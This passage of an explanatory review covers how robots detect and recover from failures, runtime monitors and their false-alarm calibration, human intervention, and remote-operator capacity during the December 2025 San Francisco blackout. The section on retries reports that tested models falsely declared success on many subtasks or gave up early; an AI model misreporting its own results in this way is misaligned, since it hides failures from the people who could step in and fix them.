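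4. The monitor compares the result with images from the start. The objects don't have to be in exactly the same places, as long as the task policy can try again.
5. If the repair fails or the policy hasn't learned it, a person carries it out.
6. After two interventions in a row, a person demonstrates the whole task.

The monitor takes about five seconds to answer, so nearly 15 seconds can pass before the robot responds to a failure.

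Recova then retrains the task policy on successful runs and human demonstrations of the task, and the recovery policy on verified repairs and human demonstrations of repairs. The table shows success over 20 trials per task at each stage.

| Task | Starting policy | After further training | With recovery skills too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack pencil box | 20% | 70% | 85% |
| Stack rings | 35% | 75% | 90% |
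| Draw tile | 25% | 85% | 90% |
| Discard tile | 15% | 80% | 85% |
| Average | 23.8% | 77.5% | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training the task policy. The recovery skills added eight successes in 80 trials, six of them in the pencil and ring tasks, where one misplaced object can block every later step. The experiment didn't test a robot that only moved its arms back and tried again, so some of those eight successes may have come from the extra attempt alone.

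People helped the robots less often as training continued. When the robots practised drawing tiles, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to show that the robots no longer needed help, since a robot that needed it in a quarter of episodes would still have about a 13% chance of completing seven without it. Liu and colleagues measured this trend on only one task. In a later 14-minute session with four robots, a person was in control for 11% of the robots' combined time.

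In simulation, Recova used recovery programs in place of the learned recovery policy. It completed 78.8% of one set of tasks and 64.9% of another, compared with 71.7% and 38.0% for the best earlier methods. None of these tests involved a remote operator. On the real robots, the operator took over through a pair of control arms at each workstation, so the tests didn't measure how well the ladder would work over a delayed link with limited camera views.

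### Telling the planner what the person did

A rescue can leave the robot with an outdated plan. If a person puts a towel from the floor into the robot's box, but the planner still lists the towel as being on the floor, the robot will go back to look for it.

Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, deal with this by having the person write a short report. Two robots, one with an arm and one carrying a box, had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish in a mock home. A language model planned their actions and could request help when the arm failed to find, grasp or place an item. A participant then moved the arm using a headset and reported the result in words, and the model used that report to plan the next steps.

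Twelve people took part. The robots collected nothing on their own, an average of 1.6 items with help on request, and 2.7 when participants controlled them throughout. With help on request, they collected nearly as many of the three easy items as they did under full control (1.0 against 1.2). The gap was larger (0.66 against 1.5) for the three hard items, which were an empty bottle that tipped over easily and crumpled paper that the robot often couldn't recognise.

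Every participant started with full control, then moved to help on request and then to the autonomous robots. Practice may therefore have improved the second result, or tiredness may have lowered it. The order can't explain the autonomous robots' result of zero, because participants didn't control them. Those robots kept searching for items they couldn't detect or had dropped without noticing.

The study shows that a person can get a stuck robot moving again, but it doesn't show how much the report to the planner helped. Measuring that would require a comparison with robots that received the same physical help but whose planner received no report. The benefit also depends on how capable the robots are on their own, so a system that already collected four items autonomously would benefit less.

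### Learning from each rescue

Learning from each rescue can reduce how often a robot needs human help. Recova's training builds on DAgger, a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. The robot acts using its current policy, and an expert labels the states it reaches with the actions the expert would have taken. The policy then trains on all the data collected so far, which includes states that its own errors led to.

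People find it hard to say how an arm should move without controlling it. In HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version of DAgger from 2019, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The policy then trains on the person's movements.

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the operator does after taking over. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar state, then completes the current step, and the episode ends there. When operators intervened without having to move the robot back first, they recorded three to ten times as much forward progress as retreat. The new rules brought the two closer to balance.

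Moving back is usually easier to learn than completing the step. A shirt can lie in many positions before a robot hangs it up, but the hanger has to go through the collar. If the robot can always get back to a good starting state, and each attempt works with probability p, its chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 50% chance per attempt, three attempts give 87.5%.

Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials with five hours of data. An earlier system reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations, although the hardware and set-up differed. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, the new method needed at most half as much data as training on ordinary demonstrations. Policies that made more recoveries also succeeded more often, but they had trained on more data, so the recoveries may not have caused the improvement.

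The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines human corrections with the robot's own attempts. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Suppose the estimate is 40 steps. If it falls to 25 after ten steps, the robot is five steps ahead of the estimate, and those ten steps' actions count as good. If it rises to 60 because the robot has dropped something, the actions that led there count as bad. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labelled as such, and then runs with the label set to "good".

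Amin and colleagues trained a robot on its own attempts and on human corrections, which they used mainly to fix large mistakes. Compared with training the same model on demonstrations, this roughly halved failures and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour in the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. On an easier laundry task, the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time after learning from its own attempts alone. People still had to judge the results and reset the scene.

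Their method labels every human correction as good, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies this rule to humanoid robots for shops. However, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that many real interventions were suboptimal and sometimes conflicted with what the robot had learned. It therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying that the robot can later improve on.

*BEE* (2026) describes a policy that follows human corrections closely in the directions where they agree and has more freedom where they vary. It averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a vision-language model to infer why a person stepped in, for example because a mug was tilting. The robot can then apply the same correction to other objects and scenes. This method averaged 61.0% progress through real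 tasks, against 35.1% for the next best method.

### When another attempt makes things worse

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the robot can restore a good starting state. That assumption fails when, for example, a cup rolls further away after each missed grasp. *LIBERO-RECOVER* found that average success fell from 38.3% when starting before a failure to 5.0% when starting after it on one group of tasks, and from 26.2% to 0.3% on another. Models that kept repeating a failed action often caused progressively worse failures. *RESETTLE* (2026) also shows cases in which the robot correctly started a recovery but then made the situation worse by touching something.

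Retries can still help a robot that changes its approach. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboARCade*, tested models on 22 long simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on individual subtasks rose from 34% on the first try to 50% after five or more. But the models wrongly reported success on 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted, depending on the model. A false report of success ends the recovery process before anyone can help. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that 79% of failed runs ended before the simulation time ran out, because the model gave up, wrongly declared success or used up its planning turns.

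A ladder must therefore check the result of each step and limit how often the robot may try. Recent systems, including *Cybo-Waiter* (2026), which controls a humanoid robot, set that limit in different ways.

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Santhanam and colleagues | Total steps, including recovery | The attempt ends |
| *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* | 11 model calls, or identical output again after one retry | The trial ends |
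| *Cybo-Waiter* | Time and retries for each subtask | The robot makes a new plan |
| *RegenHarness* | Recovery actions of each kind and in total | The robot escalates or stops |
| Liu and colleagues | One repair of up to 50 seconds | A person takes over |

*RegenHarness* can also prevent the robot from repeating a failed action without new evidence. For example, an arm that missed a cup because the cup had moved would have to look again before reaching for it.

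The right limit on retries depends on how much harm a bad attempt could do. Suppose another grasp has a 30% chance of avoiding a two-minute call to a person, and a 10% chance of breaking a glass that takes 20 minutes to clean up. On average, the attempt saves 0.6 minutes of calling and adds two minutes of cleanup, so the robot should call. With a plastic cup, it might reasonably try again. The chance of success also tends to fall with each miss, since repeated misses are evidence that the approach is wrong.

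### When the person responds badly

People who rarely intervene get little practice. They are also left with the problems the robot couldn't solve, often after several attempts have disturbed the scene. Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

In the rubbish-collection study, help sometimes went wrong even though participants were expecting a call. Some typed instructions when the robot needed them to move its arm. Others made the robots collide while placing an item in the box. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that both problems contributed to the poor results on hard items.

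Clearer requests for help make the operator's job easier. Recova turns a light red at the station that needs help, and its monitor can identify the repair needed. Hu and colleagues showed operators a map of the positions where the robot had most often worked during demonstrations, so they knew where to return it. A recording of the last few seconds would probably also help remote operators, who may not have seen the failure.

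The robot can also call a person earlier. If it detects that an object is on the floor and out of reach, more attempts only delay the rescue. Recova calls a person immediately if the robot has stalled in an intact scene or the recovery policy lacks the right skill. A robot could also call whenever its uncertainty is high, provided it can estimate that uncertainty well and the operators aren't too busy to answer. Early calls give operators more practice and a less disturbed scene, but they give up some of the savings that justify trying automatic recovery first.

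## Can the robot tell what went wrong?

Every recovery method starts with the robot noticing that it has failed, except when a person steps in unprompted. Robots are better at noticing a failure than at finding its cause.

### How runtime monitors work

A runtime monitor usually turns its measurements into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Some monitors compare the policy's successive plans. Suppose an arm plans 16 movements, makes the first eight and then plans 16 more. Both plans cover movements 9 to 16, so they should roughly agree there. If the old plan takes the arm to the left of a vase and the new one takes it to the right, the arm may hit the vase.

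Two plans can also differ because both routes are good. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) therefore sample many plans each time the robot plans and measure how far each set differs from the previous one. Their method, STAC, adds up these differences over the run.

STAC can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. If an arm drops a cup and smoothly carries its empty gripper to the shelf, its actions may stay consistent throughout. Agia and colleagues therefore combine STAC with a vision-language model in a system called Sentinel. The model uses a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit to assess whether the robot is failing. It needs video. Given only a single image, OpenAI's GPT-4o reported a failure in every run of a simulated box-closing task, including the successful ones. With video it took 14 seconds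 on average to answer, so Sentinel relies on STAC for erratic movements that need a fast response. Newer models still get outcomes wrong. The ones that Xie and colleagues tested reported success after failed attempts.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the numbers inside a vision-language-action model as it runs. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these numbers into a failure score. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step. A version of STAC needs the model to sample ten plans instead of one, which made one model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower. In one set of simulated tasks, the model's internal numbers looked similar across tasks when it was failing, which suggests that a monitor could recognise failures in tasks it had never trained on. The pattern was much less clear on a real arm with more varied tasks.

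### Setting the alarm threshold

If the threshold is too low, the monitor interrupts good runs, and if it is too high, the monitor misses failures. Engineers often set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses recordings of successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms.

Suppose they record 19 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the second highest of these 19 values. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. In general, with n recorded runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest value, where

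k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

In the example, k is 20 × 0.9, or 18. With only ten recordings, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Some monitors, including SAFE and the one in *FailureSpot* (2026), use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores vary even when nothing is wrong.

This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones. This condition is least likely to hold in unfamiliar situations, when a robot most needs a monitor. On tasks new to the monitor, SAFE exceeded its false-alarm limit in three of five sets of tests.

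Combining detectors can also weaken the limit on false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm if either of two detectors does. This can catch more failures, but if each detector is allowed to interrupt up to 5% of successful runs, the pair may interrupt up to 10%.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, a monitor designed to limit both false alarms and missed failures. It reads a model's internal numbers and is calibrated on failed runs as well as successful ones. The method accepts an alarm threshold only if statistical tests support both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated set-ups, depending on the false-alarm limit, no threshold passed. Where one did, both limits held on familiar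 tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of those set-ups.

### How many failures the monitors catch

The table compares results from real robots. The three teams measured success differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Pushing a chair, 20 runs | 10 of 10 | 1 in 10 successful runs |
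| SAFE | 13 tabletop tasks, 780 runs | Failed runs outscored successful ones 87% of the time on familiar tasks and 64% on new ones | Depends on the threshold |
| VLA-TuG | 8 tabletop tasks, 399 runs | 48% in time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones | Averaged over rates from 0% to 40% |

Sentinel has the best result, but it comes from one task and a policy trained only for that task. On their own, STAC caught eight of the ten failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), reports a detection rate of over 97% for Sentinel across simulated and real tasks. On the real robot, Sentinel raised its alarms 9.6 seconds into the run on average. It is designed to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

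SAFE's figures give the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%, so 64% on new tasks is a weak result. In one set of simulated tasks, though, SAFE flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the monitor had probably detected a difficult starting scene rather than an error.

Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. By this stricter measure, VLA-TuG caught 26% of failures on new real-robot tasks, and the better of two versions of SAFE caught 25%. Raising alarms at random at the start of each run would catch 20%. In simulation, VLA-TuG had a clearer lead, 39% to 30%, when the robot had to use an entirely new skill. The real-robot figures are rough because each calibration used only 12 to 14 successful runs. A language model labelled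 the failure times from video, and some labels may be wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if the robot rarely fails. Suppose a hypothetical robot carries out 1,000 tasks and fails at 2% of them. Its monitor detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful tasks. It catches 18 of the 20 failures but also interrupts 49 of the 980 successes, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, are real.

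The general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule, is

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of tasks that fail, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise the share of real alarms to about 65%. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would barely change it.

Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the share of VLA-TuG's alarms that are real. On familiar tasks, that minimum is 58% to 71%, depending on the false-alarm limit. But about 58% of the runs in that test failed. If only 2% had failed, the same error limits would give a minimum of just 2% to 4%, though the true share could be higher.

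How much false alarms matter depends on the response. If the robot only pauses for five seconds, 49 needless pauses add up to about four minutes. If it calls a person each time, nearly three quarters of the calls are unnecessary, and the operator may start to dismiss them. A false alarm can also trigger a recovery movement that spoils a good run, as Backtrack sometimes did. Even an accurate alarm is of little use if the cup has already fallen. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for testing monitors together with the interventions they trigger. It restores the robot to an earlier state and measures whether intervening from there helps and how much effort it takes to finish the task.

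### Failures that nobody notices

Missed failures limit what a series of recovery methods can achieve. In another invented example, a robot fails 1,000 times and its monitor detects 900 of those failures. Automatic recovery fixes 60% of the detected failures, replanning fixes half of the rest, and a person fixes 90% of what remains.

| Response | Failures it receives | Fixed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
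| Automatic recovery | 900 | 540 | 360 |
| Replanning | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| A person | 180 | 162 | 18 |

In total, 118 failures remain unresolved, including 100 that the monitor never detected. If the person could fix every detected failure, the total would fall only to 100. If the monitor instead detected 95% of failures, the total would fall to 69. The example assumes that failed repairs do no harm and that nobody else notices the missed failures. In Santhanam and colleagues' door tests, the detector had also missed most of the failures that remained.

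### Finding the cause

An alarm can prompt a robot to respond to a failure, but it doesn't show which response is needed. As Agia points out, monitoring doesn't explain why a policy behaves as it does. His method traces failures back to the demonstrations that influenced the policy. Engineers can use the results to choose better training data afterwards, but the method doesn't help a robot arm recover when it has just dropped a cup.

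Unlike most monitors, VLA-TuG sorts failures into ten types, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object. With every type weighted equally, it named the right one 2.7 times as often as always guessing the most common type on familiar real-robot tasks, but did only 8% better on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest taking the three types it rates most likely and preparing for the riskiest. A correct label, such as "failed grasp", still leaves the cause unknown.

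A wrong diagnosis can lead to a useless repair. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) replays 386 blocked attempts at tasks in which a robot uses a tool with two hands. In some, the hands were badly timed, in others the robot pushed too weakly, and 119 had both faults. Correcting both fixed 81 of those 119. Correcting only the timing fixed three, and pushing harder alone fixed none.

The robot didn't need a perfect diagnosis, though. A program that named a single cause repaired 211 of the 386 attempts within two tries. A simpler method checked only whether the two hands had overlapped, applied the matching correction, and made both corrections if that failed. It repaired 297, as many as a program given the true cause. Knowing the cause helped on the first try, with 289 repairs against the simpler method's 200. Here a poor diagnosis mostly meant an extra attempt, which is acceptable if the attempt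 does no damage.

A robot should be able to report when the evidence doesn't point to one cause. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests models on lists of possible causes, with and without the option that the cause cannot be determined. Without that option, a model has to name a cause even if the images don't show one.

### Which part failed, and whether to ask

Failures are easier to diagnose when a robot's software consists of separate modules, because a person can check or correct each one. *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this for a robot that picks up food for people who can't feed themselves. All four of its modules have to be right: one identifies the food, one locates it in the image, one chooses a skill such as skewering or scooping, and one chooses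 exactly where to apply it.

An error in one module can spread to the others. If the robot mistakes mashed potato for chicken, it may try to skewer the potato, and the mistake will seem to be in its choice of skill. Each module also gives a confidence score, but these scores are often unreliable. Banerjee and colleagues therefore adjusted each module's scores to match more closely how often it had been right. They also estimated how much effort each question would take the user, since marking on a tablet where the fork should go is harder than naming a food.

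The robot picks a module to ask about by weighing its doubt about each module against the cost of the question. It stops asking and acts when

c_expert − c < λq

Here c is the module's confidence, c_expert is the confidence the robot would have after a person's answer, q is the penalty for asking and λ weights that penalty. Suppose the person is always right, q is 0.32 and λ is 1. The robot acts if the module is 90% confident, because an answer would add only 0.1, but asks if the module is 10% confident, because an answer would add 0.9.

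Ten people without disabilities tried the robot while wearing resistance bands that restricted their movement. They found it less demanding than a version that asked about every module, and more successful than one that never asked. In a second study with ten other people, the researchers gave the robot a faulty food detector that was wrong 90% of the time but reported 65% confidence. The method did better than one that chose its questions by confidence alone.

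Two people who need help with eating also tried the method at home, and both preferred it to a robot that always asks for help and to one that never does. One would have liked to answer by voice. The other found it frustrating to wait while the robot made failed attempts, so asking too little also burdens the user. These results are encouraging, but two people are too few to conclude much. In simulation, every version of the method did worse as the person's answers became less reliable. That is a concern given the Waymo agent's wrong answer about the school bus. A vision-language-action model also has no separate modules to ask about, so the method could only decide whether to ask for help at all.

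### A button for errors the robot can't detect

Before a robot can ask for help, it has to detect that something may be wrong. If a robot waiter mishears "tea" as "coffee" and delivers coffee without spilling it, only the customer knows that it has failed, because the robot moved smoothly and completed its plan.

In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers in a mock restaurant a tablet with a single button. A customer who notices that something has gone wrong presses the button, without having to explain the problem. GPT-4o then infers the likely error from the order and a list of the robot's actions so far, and plans again.

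The robot served 21 of 38 orders correctly without the button (55%) and 43 of 50 with it (86%). The button explains only part of the difference. Customers pressed it eight times, and the robot recovered each time. Without those eight recoveries, it would have served 35 of 50 orders correctly (70%), still well above 55%. The two groups were different people, so easier orders or chance may explain the rest of the gap.

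The seven other failures apparently went unreported. Terashima and colleagues found that some customers didn't notice the robot's error, and that children in particular often didn't press the button when the robot failed. These customers were at an event and watching the robot closely, so people in an ordinary restaurant would probably catch fewer errors. Even so, average anxiety about the robot's behaviour was lower in the group with the button, at 2.2 on a five-point scale against 3.1 in the group without it, although over 90% of those with the button never pressed it.

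### When to try and when to ask

The case for stopping or asking for help is stronger when a robot can't reliably tell what went wrong. The Cruise car detected that it had hit something but misjudged where, and its response made the injury worse. Even a robot that can replan or has learned how to recover shouldn't act on a guess about the cause when being wrong could hurt someone or do something it can't undo.

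A robot that stops after every failure needs little diagnosis, but it still has to detect the failure, and each false alarm leaves it waiting for a person. In the example with 1,000 tasks, it would stop 49 times when nothing had gone wrong. A robot that has only missed a plastic cup on an open table can try again instead of stopping, even without knowing the cause, provided it checks the result.

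Remote operators can often diagnose a problem that the robot can't, but if they wait for the robot to call, they won't learn about failures it didn't detect. A company that relies on remote help therefore also needs to let people near the robot report problems. The restaurant study suggests that one button may be enough for people who notice a failure.

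## Can remote help arrive in time for a whole fleet?

Remote help makes economic sense only if one person can look after many robots. An operator can free one stuck car in a minute but not 50, so this works only if robots seldom get stuck at the same time.

### How many robots one person can look after

Researchers who study human-robot teams call the number of robots that one operator can handle the fan-out. They estimate it as

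fan-out ≈ N/I + 1

where N is the time a robot can be left alone before it needs help, and I is the time each intervention takes. Suppose a delivery robot drives for 30 minutes between problems and each problem takes three minutes to solve. While that robot drives, the operator has time to help ten others, so the fan-out is 11.

Intervention time includes the time the operator needs to understand the scene. If that adds a minute in this example, the fan-out drops from 11 to 8.5.

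A company can raise the fan-out by helping robots faster or by making them need help less often. The robotaxi company Motional told Senator Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. These figures are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show how far the total has fallen.

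### A queue of 580 cars

The formula uses averages, which work well as long as robots need help independently of one another. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 operators who can each answer one request a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and about 13 operators are busy. More than 20 requests would arrive by chance in only about 3% of minutes, and the operators would soon catch up.

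Now suppose a citywide disruption means each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The fan-out falls from 61 to 11, so 20 operators can support only 220 cars. The fleet settles at 200 cars driving, 20 getting help and 580 waiting. Since the operators answer 20 requests a minute, each car waits 580/20, or 29 minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait for an operator |
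|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 787 | Almost none | Usually none |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 180 | 9 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 380 | 19 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 580 | 29 minutes |

The queue starts to build once each car requests help more than once every 39 minutes. In the worst case in the table, about 80 requests arrive in the first minute, and after ten minutes about 360 cars are waiting. If each car then went back to requesting help once an hour, the operators would need about 50 minutes to clear the backlog.

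Cars waiting in junctions also block other traffic, which may cause more cars to ask for help.

The company would need about 73 operators to prevent this queue, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also withdraw 580 cars without losing any service, because 200 of the remaining 220 would still be moving. But it would have to do so early, because a car already waiting for an operator can't drive away until one answers.

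### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reports. Traffic lights went out across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the requests came faster than the agents could answer them, and cars waited at junctions until an agent replied.

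In a filing to a California regulator, Waymo (2026) gave the following sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals are dark, but the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
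| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, close to the 800 in the example above. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If the cars had asked about each crossing, they would have averaged only about 11 requests a minute over the 11 hours. That average looks manageable, but it doesn't reflect the surge at 5 p.m.

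The regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a car can't proceed for at least 120 seconds without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of them in the area, nearly two per car, for a total of at least 53 hours standing still. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had causes other than slow answers, such as congested merges.

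The regulator also asked how long the stops had lasted, but Waymo gave no durations, so a typical wait could have been three minutes or thirty. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had at first withheld even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. The account's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stops. The surge also slowed Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews, and city staff once waited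 almost an hour for a response.

### Too many requests or poor management?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that some experts first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their agents. Waymo instead blames the backlog of requests, which is more troubling in one respect, because a backlog can form even when every car and phone mast is working.

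Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the example queue, more than half of the eventual backlog forms in the first ten minutes.

The better time to suspend the service was probably just after 5 p.m., and an automatic alarm could have gone off then. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Suspending the service at noon would have been harder to justify, because the cars were still operating adequately and people needed them while the city's trains ran a reduced service during the blackout.

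In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. If three cars stand nose to tail, answering the rear car's request doesn't help until the front car moves. Smith suggests that companies may have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their software handles each car separately. He also suspects that prioritizing requests badly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. In the example, if half of the answers went to cars that couldn't move, about 100 cars would be driving instead of 200.

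Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests for remote help. It can now mark a region as blacked out and tell its cars. At the hearing, a Waymo manager said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

This should shorten the queue far more than adding a few agents would. It also removes a human check that Waymo once considered worthwhile. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage without it, but Waymo hasn't published how often agents told a car not to go, the figure needed to judge how useful the check was.

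The remedy is also specific to blackouts. An earthquake could damage roads, signals and phone networks together, and the cars would then need help with new situations but might be unable to contact remote staff. Koopman wants Waymo to hold disaster drills with city officials. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations. Both think companies should need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

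Cars in one fleet can also fail together because they run the same software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls from November 2026 that each appear to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. One concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled them by hand.

### One operator, four requests

Operators also get worse at helping when several robots need them at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but they didn't check whether the participant's route led anywhere useful.

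To direct a car, participants tried choosing from paths the software proposed, placing points for the car to follow, and drawing the whole path with the mouse. At the default zoom, choosing a path took at least three inputs per car, placing points at least seven, and drawing at least ten.

When participants received more requests, they missed more of them and left cars standing longer. Their average workload score, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 for one request to 9.5 for four. Drawing paths was the worst method, especially with four cars. Choosing a proposed path led to the least neglect and the lowest workload, and participants clearly preferred it.

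The fan-out formula would predict part of this, because quicker interventions leave time for more cars. But in the formula, the length of an intervention doesn't depend on how many other robots are waiting. In the experiment, people with several requests spent over a quarter of their viewing time on a second car's camera and kept cars less well centred in their lanes than people with one request did.

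The participants were 18 to 28 years old and had never operated vehicles remotely, so trained staff would probably do better. But the simulation had no network delay, and all the cars were stuck at the same kind of roadworks. An operator who switches from a dark junction in San Francisco to a flooded street in Atlanta has more to take in.

### Deciding which robot comes first

Some participants wanted the screen to switch automatically to the most urgent car. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that could support this. Each car sends a short message with nearby lane markings, the objects around it and the path it intends to take. A language model then writes a brief explanation for the operator and scores the urgency from 0 to 10. A safe and efficient plan scores 0, a safe but inefficient one 5, and an immediate danger 10.

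The messages are about 40 kilobytes each, compared with about 25 megabytes for the raw camera images. The smaller size matters in an emergency, when thousands of people may be using the same mobile network. In the researchers' tests on a public 5G network, the messages arrived in 80 to 200 milliseconds, while the images took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds.

Peng and colleagues trained and tested the model on recorded drives. To create bad plans, they replaced the human driver's path with a different manoeuvre, such as accelerating when the driver had kept a steady speed. Another model drafted the explanations and scores, and people corrected them. FleetAgent had a 19.9% lower rate of what the researchers call intervention failure than a general-purpose model given the same scenes as text. They didn't measure whether these scores would help operators clear a real queue faster.

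A blackout would be a difficult case for this scale. A car waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out is safe but inefficient, so hundreds of cars might score 5, and the operator would still have to choose among them. The score also rates each car's own plan, but a car that is blocking an ambulance or ten other robotaxis should come first even if its plan is harmless.

The model may also be too slow. It took 4.4 seconds per car on one graphics processor, so scoring 800 cars one by one would take about an hour. A company would need many processors or have to score cars in batches. Ranking also only changes which cars wait. It helps the ambulance, but with 20 operators and 80 requests a minute, most cars still stay where they are.

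### What companies disclose about waiting times

To calculate a company's fan-out, an outsider needs to know how often its robots request help and how long each answer takes. The seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned kept the first figure secret. The table shows what they disclosed about location and message delay, based on their letters and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

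| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way message delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
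| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

These delays measure how long a message takes to travel. A stoppage event lasts at least two minutes, which is 480 times as long as Waymo's overseas message delay. Markey had also asked how long a car waits, on average and at worst, before a person begins to help. Waymo answered that advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time. None of the letters includes the longest wait, which matters most in a blackout.

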